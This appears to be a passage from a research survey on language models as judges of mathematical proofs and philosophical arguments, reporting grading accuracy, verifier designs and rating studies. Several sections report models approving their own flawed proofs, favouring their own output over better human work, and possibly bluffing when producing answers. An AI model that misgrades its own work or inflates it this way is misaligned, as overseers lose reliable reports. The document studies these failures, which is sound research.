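GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts across the widest range of subjects, but it still passed 38.0 per cent of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 per cent of them.

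A judge's overall pass rate can be close to the experts' even when it misgrades many individual proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2 per cent of the proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7 per cent than any other judge, but it accepted 39.6 per cent of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3 per cent of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677. DeepSeek-V3 would reject about 83 of these and accept about 128 of the 323 flawed ones, for a total of 722. The two kinds of mistake largely cancel out in the total.

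The judges' leniency varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 marked about 0.15 too low. The researchers think experts accept certain routine steps in complex analysis without seeing them written out, while these models deduct marks when they are left out. A general instruction to be stricter would make marking more accurate in combinatorics but less accurate in complex analysis.

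The researchers also compared two marking rubrics. One allowed steps that a specialist would find trivial, while the other penalised students for using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the first and 0.67 under the second, and the researchers conclude that such instructions have little effect on the model's marks. The evidence is limited because the experts had used only the first rubric, so a judge that followed the second should have given marks further from theirs.

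This finding is also consistent with the benefit of marking schemes on ProofBench. Those schemes gave o3 information it had lacked about each problem, whereas both of GPT-5.2 Pro's rubrics were already specific to the problem and differed mainly in what they allowed.

### Do small models need a reference solution?

Naik and colleagues tested judges without giving them reference solutions or marking schemes, which is closer to checking a new result. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, so a judge that accepts every proof scores 50 per cent.

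Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7 per cent at judging proofs, and the small open model Qwen3.5-35B scored 76.6 per cent. The small models were less accurate than the large ones mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while their false rejection rate was only 1.1 points higher. They were also less consistent when asked about the same proof three times, giving the same verdict every time up to 25 percentage points less often than the large models.

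Prompt wording mattered even for strong judges. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. With that prompt, the model accepted almost no bad proofs, but only because it rejected so many good ones.

Naik and colleagues then used an automated search to find prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B notice specific errors. With a set of 12 prompts, the model found the right error in at least one attempt for 137 of 140 flawed proofs. One of these prompts uses the model's tendency to supply missing arguments by instructing it to repair the proof and to reject the original if it needed any repairs.

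Checking a proof twelve times also gives the model more chances to reject a good one by mistake, and some of these prompts led it to reject more than a third of good proofs. A second search looked for a better balance between catching flawed proofs and accepting good ones. The resulting method collects 12 verdicts, five from a general prompt and seven from specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight are favourable. It raised the open models' balanced accuracy by up to about 9 points and brought Qwen3.5-35B level with much larger models. This comparison somewhat favours the small model, because it used twelve verdicts and the larger models used one.

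*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave the judges a reference solution and found no gap for the best cheap models. The test used 200 olympiad proofs that experts had marked from 0 to 7, with 6 as the pass mark. Cohen's kappa, in the third column, adjusts agreement for chance, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Cohen's kappa | Cost of 200 verdicts |
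|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Rejects everything | 71.5% | 0 | – |

The order of the top four models means little. The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's best of four runs, which averaged 85.1 per cent. However, statistical tests support the claim that GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are at most 5 points worse than the two expensive models.

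Grayzel also combined the three cheap judges on a larger set of 1,000 proofs. When accepting a proof took two of the three votes, the false acceptance rate was about 16 per cent and the false rejection rate about 9 per cent. Requiring all three votes cut false acceptances to about 7 per cent but raised false rejections to about 22 per cent. The stricter rule makes sense when accepting a bad proof would have serious consequences, though experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs it passed.

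Some of those disagreements may be matters of judgement. When GPT-5.5 re-marked 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks, it agreed with the experts on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18. Its verdict often depended on questions such as whether a competitor may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

Grayzel suggests that a judge has less work to do when it is given a reference solution. This is plausible, because the judge then needs less skill at producing solutions itself. But the comparison with Naik and colleagues is indirect, because the two studies used different sets of proofs and different measures of accuracy. Naik and colleagues mostly counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks.

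### Partial credit for planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a reference solution more directly by having models grade the same proofs with and without one. They made 48 proofs by planting subtle errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where the errors should lower the mark by specific amounts. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

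Two experts had an agreement score of 0.76 with each other. None of the 14 models reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and without them the best score was 0.53. The extra material helped most models, but some of the smaller ones did better without it because they could not follow the reference solution and invented details.

Size was also a poor predictor of how well models graded here. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.64 when the researchers took its most common grade over 16 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.45 and gave 1.4 points too many on average.

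Ospanov and colleagues improved some judges by having them defend a grade before choosing one. The model first writes a case for each grade from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly picks a grade and rates how fair the case for it is. At round t, it picks the grade with the highest value of

m + c√(2 ln t / n)

where m is the average rating of that grade so far, n is the number of ratings it has received, and c is a constant. The first term favours grades with a convincing defence, and the second favours grades that the model has seldom examined. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method appears to correct excessive generosity more than it improves a judge that was already fairly strict.

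The results cover 48 proofs of six problems, so small differences between models are uncertain, and neither of these two models is among the strongest now available. Still, the results suggest that deciding how many points to deduct for a mistake is harder for models than deciding whether a proof passes.

### Research proofs and unstated conventions

Research proofs are harder to grade because they rely on results and conventions that only specialists know. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Yifeng Sun, 2026) tested a system that checks such proofs one step at a time. The test used 21 AI-written proofs (11 valid and 10 flawed) from First Proof, a challenge based on unpublished research problems.

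For each step, the system tries to write a fuller derivation of the same conclusion by the same route. It must list what it takes from the proof, what it takes from outside and what it treats as routine background. It must also prove every outside result or cite a precise source for it, and check that the result's conditions hold. The system then marks the step as verified, flawed or open. Before rejecting a proof for a flawed step, it checks again whether the flaw is real. It also rejects a proof if it stops making progress on an open step.

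The table shows averages over three runs. To get credit for a flawed proof, a judge also had to identify a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, full step-level system | 8 | 10 |

The full system accepted no flawed proofs. All three simpler methods accepted one of them because it presented false mathematics in a rigorous style. However, the full system scored 18 out of 21 overall, the same as reading each sentence separately, because it rejected one more valid proof than that method did.

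All three of the system's false rejections involved conventions that the proofs left unstated. Two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which specialists assume are positive but the stated definition allows to be zero. The third relied on a group being linear, which experts in that field assume but the general definition does not guarantee. The system flagged real gaps in the text but failed to account for what the intended readers would assume, which a human reviewer could check by asking the author.

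The test is also small, and its material was public. Sun discarded runs whose records showed that the system had come across discussions of the challenge. When Sun simply asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, it judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects the model had seen related material in training, but the elaborate procedure may not be necessary.

Formal proofs avoid unstated assumptions, but reviewers still have to judge their quality. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) had six models compare early and accepted versions of 218 contributions to Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. The models preferred the version that human reviewers had accepted between 63.5 and 80.8 per cent of the time.

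### When the expert's solution is wrong

All these tests assume the experts are correct, an assumption that becomes less safe as models improve. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, gave the right final answer to 49.

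GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have missed several more. When Chandra and colleagues checked these cases with the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. The physicists corrected them, and its answer turned out to be right in every case.

The model exposed these errors by solving the problems, since nobody had asked it to judge the physicists' work. People then found the mistakes by checking where the two answers disagreed. The solve-and-compare method worked well here because the model was accurate enough to make any mismatch worth investigating.

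The episode also shows that reference solutions can mislead judges. A judge that trusted the physicists' original solutions would have marked GPT-6 Astra's correct answers as wrong. But without web access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly dismissed two solvable problems as impossible, so a strong model's objection is a reason to check an expert's work but doesn't prove the work wrong.

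## Can a model judge its own reasoning?

A model can catch many mistakes in its own reasoning, but how many depends on how it checks. Three separate problems make checking harder. The chain of thought that led to a solution may still be in the model's context when it checks that solution. The model may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. It may also favor text that resembles its own.

People also have trouble judging their own arguments. In experiments by Trouche and colleagues, participants often rejected their own arguments when they thought a stranger had written them. Developers can create a similar situation for a model by starting a new session and showing it only its finished solution.

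### Two findings from 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models review and revise their own answers to reasoning problems. Without outside feedback, the revisions did not improve the models' reasoning.

Revising is risky for a model that is usually right. Suppose it answers a share p of questions correctly, then fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones. Its accuracy becomes

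p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

which is an improvement only if (1 − p)f is greater than ph. A model that starts at 80 per cent has to fix its wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils its right ones. The better a model is at production, the more accurate its evaluation must be before revision helps at all.

Tyen and colleagues, also in 2023, traced the difficulty to finding mistakes. Models often failed to locate a mistake themselves but could often correct it once told where it was. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), Nie, Ye and colleagues built a checking system, described below, on a similar idea.

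Reasoning models have weakened both findings. DeepSeek-R1 learned to go back over its earlier steps without outside help, and o1-mini was much better than GPT-4o at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench. But Liu (2026), a mathematician who helped build several of the systems that now write and check research proofs, still judges in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that self-checking reduces errors "only mildly". This is an impression from helping to build those systems, and Liu gives no figures.

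### When the chain of thought stays in view

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a leading model wrote and checked a research-level proof in the same session, it could approve its own flawed proof. An and colleagues attribute this to the prover's reasoning, which was still in the session and made the model more inclined to accept its own argument. They don't report how often this happened.

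The pens problem suggests one way a model's chain of thought could make it harder for the model to judge its own solution. Suppose the chain of thought explains the 4 in solution B as a discount of a pound per pack, but the submitted solution is only "12 − 4 = 8". A reader who can see the chain of thought may not notice that the solution gives no reason for the subtraction. Someone who sees only the solution is more likely to notice.

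In Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, a generator writes a candidate solution and a separate verifier checks it for flaws. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a solution that the verifier finds correct becomes the final output, while one that needs minor fixes goes to a reviser. The process continues until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. All three parts call a Gemini base model.

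Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that their model recognised flaws it had overlooked while writing when they separated the final output from the chain of thought and added suitable prompts. They give this as the reason for their system's design. They offer two possible explanations: training may encourage a model to guess or bluff when it produces an answer, or a long chain of thought may act as misleading support, raising the probability that the model assigns to a wrong solution. Hiding the chain should be enough if the second explanation is right, but the new instructions may matter more if the first is. Feng and colleagues hid the chain and changed the instructions together, so their observation can't show which explanation is right.

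Aletheia outperformed Gemini Deep Think, an agent on the same base model without the separate verifier, on two sets of problems. On 30 olympiad-level proof problems, it scored 93 per cent and did better than Deep Think at every amount of computation tested. On a harder set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60 per cent of the problems, but more than 82 per cent of those solutions were right. Much of the value of a separate verifier is that the system can admit failure instead of submitting a bad proof. However, the comparison covers the whole design, including the revision step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of checking a proof afresh.

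Feng and colleagues also compared Aletheia with Deep Think on 13 Erdős problems, which come from the hundreds of open questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left and that are tracked in a public database. Deep Think solved only 8 of the 13, while using about twice the computation. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because they chose those problems from the ones Aletheia had already answered correctly, and a second run of Aletheia might have missed a few too.

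The full Erdős experiment shows that a separate verifier can still accept many bad solutions. Aletheia attempted 700 problems listed as open and returned 212 solutions. Mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask.

That is a poor result for anyone reading the output, but it makes the verifier look worse than it was, because correct solutions to open problems are rare. If every problem without a returned solution had ended in a flawed draft, the verifier would have passed 137 of 625 flawed final drafts, or 22 per cent. The base model was also older. On First Proof, the set of unpublished research problems, two runs with newer models each returned solutions to six of the ten problems. Most of the experts consulted accepted four solutions from one run and five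 from the other.

### Blind spots that a new session keeps

A new session hides the chain of thought, but the same model still reads the proof. In their earliest attempts, An and colleagues used separate calls to one model for proving and checking. They report, again without figures, that the checker still often missed subtle flaws in the proofs. They attribute this to shared habits of reasoning, but it's also possible that the flaws were hard to see and any other model would have missed them. The same doubt applies to Bandyopadhyay's tests, in which models judged their own answers about a passage.

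Repeated checks can help to show whether a model has a blind spot or misses errors at random. Suppose a model misses a fifth of all errors each time it checks. If the misses are random and independent, only 4 per cent of errors (0.2²) will get past two checks, and less than 1 per cent will get past three. If the model misses the same fifth every time, further checks won't catch any more errors.

Nie and colleagues collected up to 64 verdicts per solution from GPT-OSS-120B and rejected a solution when enough of them were negative. At a fixed false rejection rate, collecting more verdicts caught more flawed solutions at first, then stopped helping. This suggests that the model missed some flaws by chance and consistently missed others. GPT-OSS-120B had not written these solutions, but there is no obvious reason why it would catch more flaws in its own.

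An and colleagues gave the checker a more exact task in response to the failures they had seen. In each round of QED, a prover writes a complete proof, and checkers with no access to the prover's reasoning examine the proof in two stages.

In the first stage, a checker compares the claim proved with the original problem word by word, because models sometimes prove an easier statement. It also looks for parts of the problem that the proof leaves out, looks up every cited theorem to confirm that the source contains it, and checks that the subgoals together imply the main claim. Only if the proof passes does a second checker examine it step by step. Another agent then uses the reports to decide whether to accept the proof or begin a new round, in which the prover is told what went wrong.

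The prover must also mark each original, nontrivial step and write it out in full, without phrases like "clearly". This is a sensible precaution because models often overlooked missing steps in VAIR solutions, and a gap is easier to notice when the hard parts of a proof are marked. When An and colleagues removed the requirement on two probability problems, the prover worked out the easier half of the argument and only sketched the harder half.

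QED fully solved five of 18 research projects from mathematicians who knew of no existing solutions. In the runs where GPT-5.5 checked the proofs, it had also written them. It accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17.

A model can therefore be a reliable judge of its own proofs, at least when it accepts them. But even if the 17 accepted proofs were independent, the true error rate among accepted proofs could be as high as about 16 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and several of the 17 probably come from the same project. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were good, so the false rejection rate is unknown, and a very harsh checker could have produced the same results.

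In the early attempts, having the same model check a proof in a new session was not enough. The finished system also used the same model to write and check proofs, but it accepted no flawed proofs in these runs. The most obvious difference is the finished system's list of specific checks, although the models may also have improved in the meantime.

### A preference for its own work

Self-preference is easy to overstate, because a model that rates its own work highly may be right. Suppose a model compares its responses with a rival's in 100 pairs, and experts prefer the model's response in 60. A judge that errs a tenth of the time in either direction would choose its own response in 58 pairs (54 correctly and 4 wrongly). If it chooses its own in 78 pairs, including 20 of the 40 where the rival did better, it is favouring itself, since it wrongly chose the rival's response only twice. The distribution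 of mistakes is therefore better evidence of self-preference than the number of times a model picks itself.

According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce the bias and can make it worse.

The research group Epoch AI noticed self-preference while testing models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It holds the models to the standard it expects of people. In October 2026 the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong) found in the next round, in November, that none of six recent models met the standard for employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

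A model that rates its own draft above an expert's has no reason to revise it, so this preference matters more in practice than a slight bias between two good answers. The preference could come from a blind spot rather than a bias toward the model's own style. A model that can't recognise what makes a research plan good will leave it out when writing a plan and won't notice that it's missing when comparing plans. One way to tell these causes apart is to have each model also judge work of the same quality by other models. A model with a blind spot should overrate all of the work, while one biased toward its own style should overrate mainly its own.

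### Proposing an error, then confirming it

Nie and colleagues start from the idea behind the 2023 result on finding and fixing mistakes. Finding an error requires searching the whole solution for anything that might be wrong, while deciding whether one suspected error is real is a narrower task. Their system, OSVerify, gives the two tasks to separate agents, which can run on the same model.

The first agent, the proposer, splits the solution into two parts at a suitable point, then splits each part again if it is long enough. Two rounds of splitting give up to seven passages to examine: the whole solution, two halves and four quarters. For each passage, the proposer sees the problem and the full solution but concentrates on that passage, and lists anything that might invalidate the argument. It doesn't matter much at this stage if many of the suspected flaws aren't real.

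The second agent, the validator, receives the problem, the solution and one suspected error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system runs the validator 16 times on each suspected error, and the share of "serious" verdicts becomes that error's score. A solution's score is the highest score among its suspected errors, because one serious error is enough to invalidate it. The system rejects the solution if its score exceeds a threshold.

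Nie and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B on research problems to compare judging whole solutions with judging single suspected errors. They measured AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for suspected errors. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because some suspicions may be easy to dismiss, but the complete system's performance also suggests that judging suspected errors is more accurate.

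The table shows the share of flawed solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rejected while rejecting at most 5 per cent of the good ones. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems. Voting means combining 16 verdicts on the whole solution.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole solution | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
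| Voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single verdict rejected more good solutions than the limit allowed. On FirstProof-Eval, OSVerify did better than voting at every compute budget Nie and colleagues tried, so extra computation doesn't explain its advantage.

They care most about the time of the experts who read whatever passes. If p is the share of good solutions, s the share of flawed solutions rejected and r the false rejection rate, the number of solutions an expert reads for each good one is

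1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) / (p(1 − r))

If one solution in ten is good, the FirstProof-Eval figures mean that an expert would read about seven solutions to find a good one after voting, and about five after OSVerify.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold, for both voting and OSVerify, on the same solutions they used for the test. Liu reports 50, 37 and 35 good solutions, so the 5 per cent limit allows only one or two false rejections, and a single unusual solution can move the threshold. On Putnam100, the good solutions were official ones and the flawed ones came from models, so differences in style may have made some of the flawed ones easier to identify.

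Taking the highest score also has a drawback. With no false rejections allowed, OSVerify with the untrained validator could not reject anything on Putnam100, because the validator kept confirming a suspected error in at least one good solution. Training the validator raised the rejection rate to 85.8 per cent.

### What each remedy can fix

A model that checks a solution in a new session containing only the problem and the solution can't see the chain of thought behind it. The new session doesn't remove blind spots, and it probably doesn't remove self-preference, since the solution still reads like the model's own work. But it can be enough for a model to reject its own proofs. Rethlas, one of the systems Liu describes, gives its verifier a new session for every submission. On a problem about matroids, a kind of combinatorial structure, Rethlas produced drafts in three runs, and the verifier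 rejected all of them. The logs showed that Rethlas had confused closely related concepts.

Using a different model to judge the reasoning should remove a model's preference for its own style, unless the two models write alike. It removes blind spots only where the models' weaknesses differ, and one case suggests that those weaknesses can overlap a good deal. Liu and two other mathematicians had an AI-assisted draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in twelve rounds of checking. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. In this case, searching differently helped more than adding a second company's models. However, Liu helped develop OSVerify, and a single case doesn't show how often it raises false alarms.

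Of these remedies, only splitting the role has good evidence of reducing blind spots without changing the model. Blind spots remain because the validator can confirm only errors that the proposer has suggested. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify accepted about 15 per cent of flawed solutions, mainly because the proposer had not found a fatal error in them. When Nie and colleagues kept the same underlying model but replaced the proposer with a method that checks a proof in self-contained blocks, the share accepted fell to under 6 per cent. Some of the model's apparent blind spots therefore came from how it had searched for errors.

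The approach also works with strong models. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with GPT-6 Astra on 11 OpenAI preprints, and it found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's internal models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after corrections.

Whether a split role reduces self-preference is still unclear. Taste probably matters less when a validator decides whether one particular step fails than when a judge compares two essays. But Nie and colleagues tested the split role on proofs, where it is usually possible to establish whether a suspected error is real. The models at Epoch AI judged work in which no single step determines which version is better.

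## Can models judge arguments that have no agreed answer?

The best models can rank criticisms of a philosophical argument roughly as experts do, but they agree with the experts less closely than the experts agree with one another. Philosophy is especially hard to evaluate because its questions have no agreed answers. A judge model can't check an argument by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, and outcome-based training has no known correct answer to reward.

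Philosophical arguments are also a cleaner test of evaluation because they have no answer key, so a model can't as easily rely on its skill at producing answers. The closest it can come to comparing answers is to accept an argument because its conclusion matches the model's own. That is a poor guide, since most conclusions have both good and bad arguments for them. The lack of an answer key also means that researchers need another way to establish which verdicts are right.

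### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if people can't realistically find out the true answer and have no accepted method for settling it, but can still make progress by considering arguments. Whether people have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a chemical causes cancer is not, because experiments can settle it. Some subjects contain both kinds of question. In voting theory, for example, a proof can show that no voting system has a certain set of properties, but it can't show which of those properties a fair system needs.

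They propose judging individual arguments and leaving the conclusions open. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could answer with the trolley problem, a set of cases in which people's moral judgements seem to depend on more than the consequences. Or he could object that utilitarianism runs into trouble when amounts of good are infinite. Alice and Bob may never agree about utilitarianism, but they can probably agree that both objections are reasonable if she hasn't already answered them. They can also agree that the objection about infinity hardly matters if she was defending utilitarianism only for finite cases.

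As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that few major philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. That supports only part of the proposal, since people can agree that an objection is important and still disagree about how much it weakens its target. Their dataset is a better test because the experts had to rate that weakening numerically.

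The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Most of the positions come from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. The researchers deliberately included some critiques on which their best judge models had disagreed and some that those models had wrongly rated highly.

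Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people added 512 ratings between them. Rating a short critique of a short position took about 5 to 15 minutes. The raters used seven scales, each from 0 to 1:

- Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is how much of the critique is true.
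- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means.
- Dead weight is how much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument.
- Single issue is whether the critique keeps to one objection.
- The overall rating starts from centrality times strength, then allows for insight, errors and padding.

If a critique lowers a convinced reader's confidence in the position from 1 to 1 − p, its centrality times its strength should equal p. In one example, the position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because it frees them from voting strategically. The critique is that a voter who likes candidate A slightly more than B and hates C does best to vote for A alone if she is sure that C can't win, so she still has to think strategically. One expert gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength,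 while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both experts gave the critique 0.35 overall.

Under the instructions, criticism that only sounds good scores poorly. Pointing out that most philosophers reject a view adds nothing to a critique's strength score, and neither does complaining that a position fails to justify its claims without saying which claims. If a position has two equally plausible readings, a critique that refutes only one gets a very low score.

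### The case of Aunt Dahlia

Many philosophers think that purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion, an idea they trace to David Hume. One position in the dataset claims to do it with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. According to the position, both premises are also factual, since premise 1 describes what someone believes and premise 2 describes whether her beliefs are true.

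A bad critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". A good critique objects to premise 2 instead. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to mean, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. Three experts rated both critiques, and Cooper and colleagues also print Claude Opus 4's rating of the bad one:

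| Scale | Bad critique, three experts | Bad critique, Claude Opus 4 | Good critique, three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

Claude Opus 4 missed the difference between reporting a belief and asserting it. If Aunt Dahlia believed that the moon was made of cheese, a report of her belief would be true whatever the moon was made of. In the same way, premise 1 can be true even if Bertie has no duty to marry anyone. Someone who thinks that there are no moral duties could accept it. We can't conclude anything about what Bertie ought to do until we add premise 2, so premise 2 must contain the moral claim.

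The model nearly identified this. In its evaluation, it described premise 1 as "grammatically descriptive", but then decided that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. It never considered whether premise 1 could be true while the conclusion was false. It also repeated the position's description of premise 2 without re-examining the premise.

The bad critique resembles solution B to the pens problem. It is right that the argument fails to get from facts to morality, but it gives the wrong reason. A judge that already agrees that the argument fails may not examine the reason closely, much as people do when they show belief bias. We can't tell from one case whether this misled Claude Opus 4, and Cooper and colleagues say more simply that the model reached its verdict "without actually thinking very much". They consider the failure fairly typical. Including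 rated examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some mistakes of this kind.

### How well the models ranked critiques

Only a few of the strongest models predicted the experts' overall ratings with a smaller squared error than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average rating of a little over 0.3. That comparison is harsh, because a model can have a large error just from rating critiques too high. For their main results, the researchers therefore measured only whether a model ranked critiques of the same position correctly.

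Suppose that the expert rates critique i above critique j, with overall ratings rᵢ and rⱼ. The model's loss on that pair is:

- 0 if it also rates i higher
- (rᵢ − rⱼ) / 2 if it rates them equally
- rᵢ − rⱼ if it rates j higher

The researchers average the losses over the pairs for each position, then over positions. Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02. Reversing the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia would give a loss of 1, because Emery Cooper rated them 0 and 1. But a model that gave the bad critique 0.9 and the good one 0.95 would have no loss on that pair, so a model can have a low ranking loss and still rate a worthless critique highly.

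These are some of the results for 856 pairs, measured against Emery Cooper's ratings:

| Judge | Ranking loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Random ratings put half the pairs in the wrong order, so a judge that reversed every pair would have a loss of about 0.35. GPT-5's loss is about 23 per cent of that, which means it got that share of the comparisons wrong when each is weighted by the difference between the expert's ratings. The margins of error are nearly 0.02 either way, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

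More capable models generally did better. Cooper and colleagues had thought they might not, because training a model to please users could make it a worse judge, and safety training could make it less willing to question widely accepted ideas.

Reasoning modes made little difference. In ten comparisons between a model with its reasoning mode on and the same or a closely related model without it, reasoning helped in six, hurt in three and had no effect in one. The largest difference was 0.015. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. The prompt may also have narrowed the difference, because it told every model to think step by step. The models without a reasoning mode therefore wrote a chain of thought too, so the comparison shows only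 that a longer or more highly trained one added little.

### How far the experts agree

All these scores depend on the experts' ratings, and mostly on one expert's. To compare people with models, Cooper and colleagues used a second measure that also counts how far each rating is from the expert's. It gives half the weight to the overall rating and the rest to the other scales, counting centrality times strength as one scale. Claude Opus 4's error on the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia, measured against Emery Cooper's ratings, is 0.5 × 0.9 for the overall rating, 0.2 × 0.9 for centrality times strength and 0.1 × 1 for correctness, a total of 0.73. The model's average error was 0.242.

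The table compares each of three other experts with GPT-5 on the critiques that expert rated. Both error columns are measured against Emery Cooper's first ratings.

| Other expert | Critiques in common | Expert's average error | GPT-5's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

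GPT-5's errors were 28 to 50 per cent larger than the experts', but the experts' own errors were large enough to show that the ratings are partly subjective.

The researchers tested agreement more thoroughly on 52 critiques, which four of them rated independently and then discussed for seven to eight hours. Two more raters covered part of the set. Raters were supposed to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not because others disagreed. Before the discussions, their ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. This comparison somewhat favours the human raters, because their own ratings went into the average. After the discussions, their differences shrank to 0.058 to 0.069, and only three large disagreements remained.

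In one case, the raters largely agreed about the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true, as expected under the proposal. But raters don't always agree about a critique's strength. One critique responds to the position that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom because only active interference by others can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to say that a person whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but a person born without legs is not. Four experts rated this critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall because they disagreed about how compelling the example was.

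Differences in how raters interpreted the critiques caused more trouble than differences in their intuitions. Model-written critiques sometimes make a good point almost by accident, then add an explanation that shows no understanding of it. A rater who knows the good version of the argument can easily read it into the critique.

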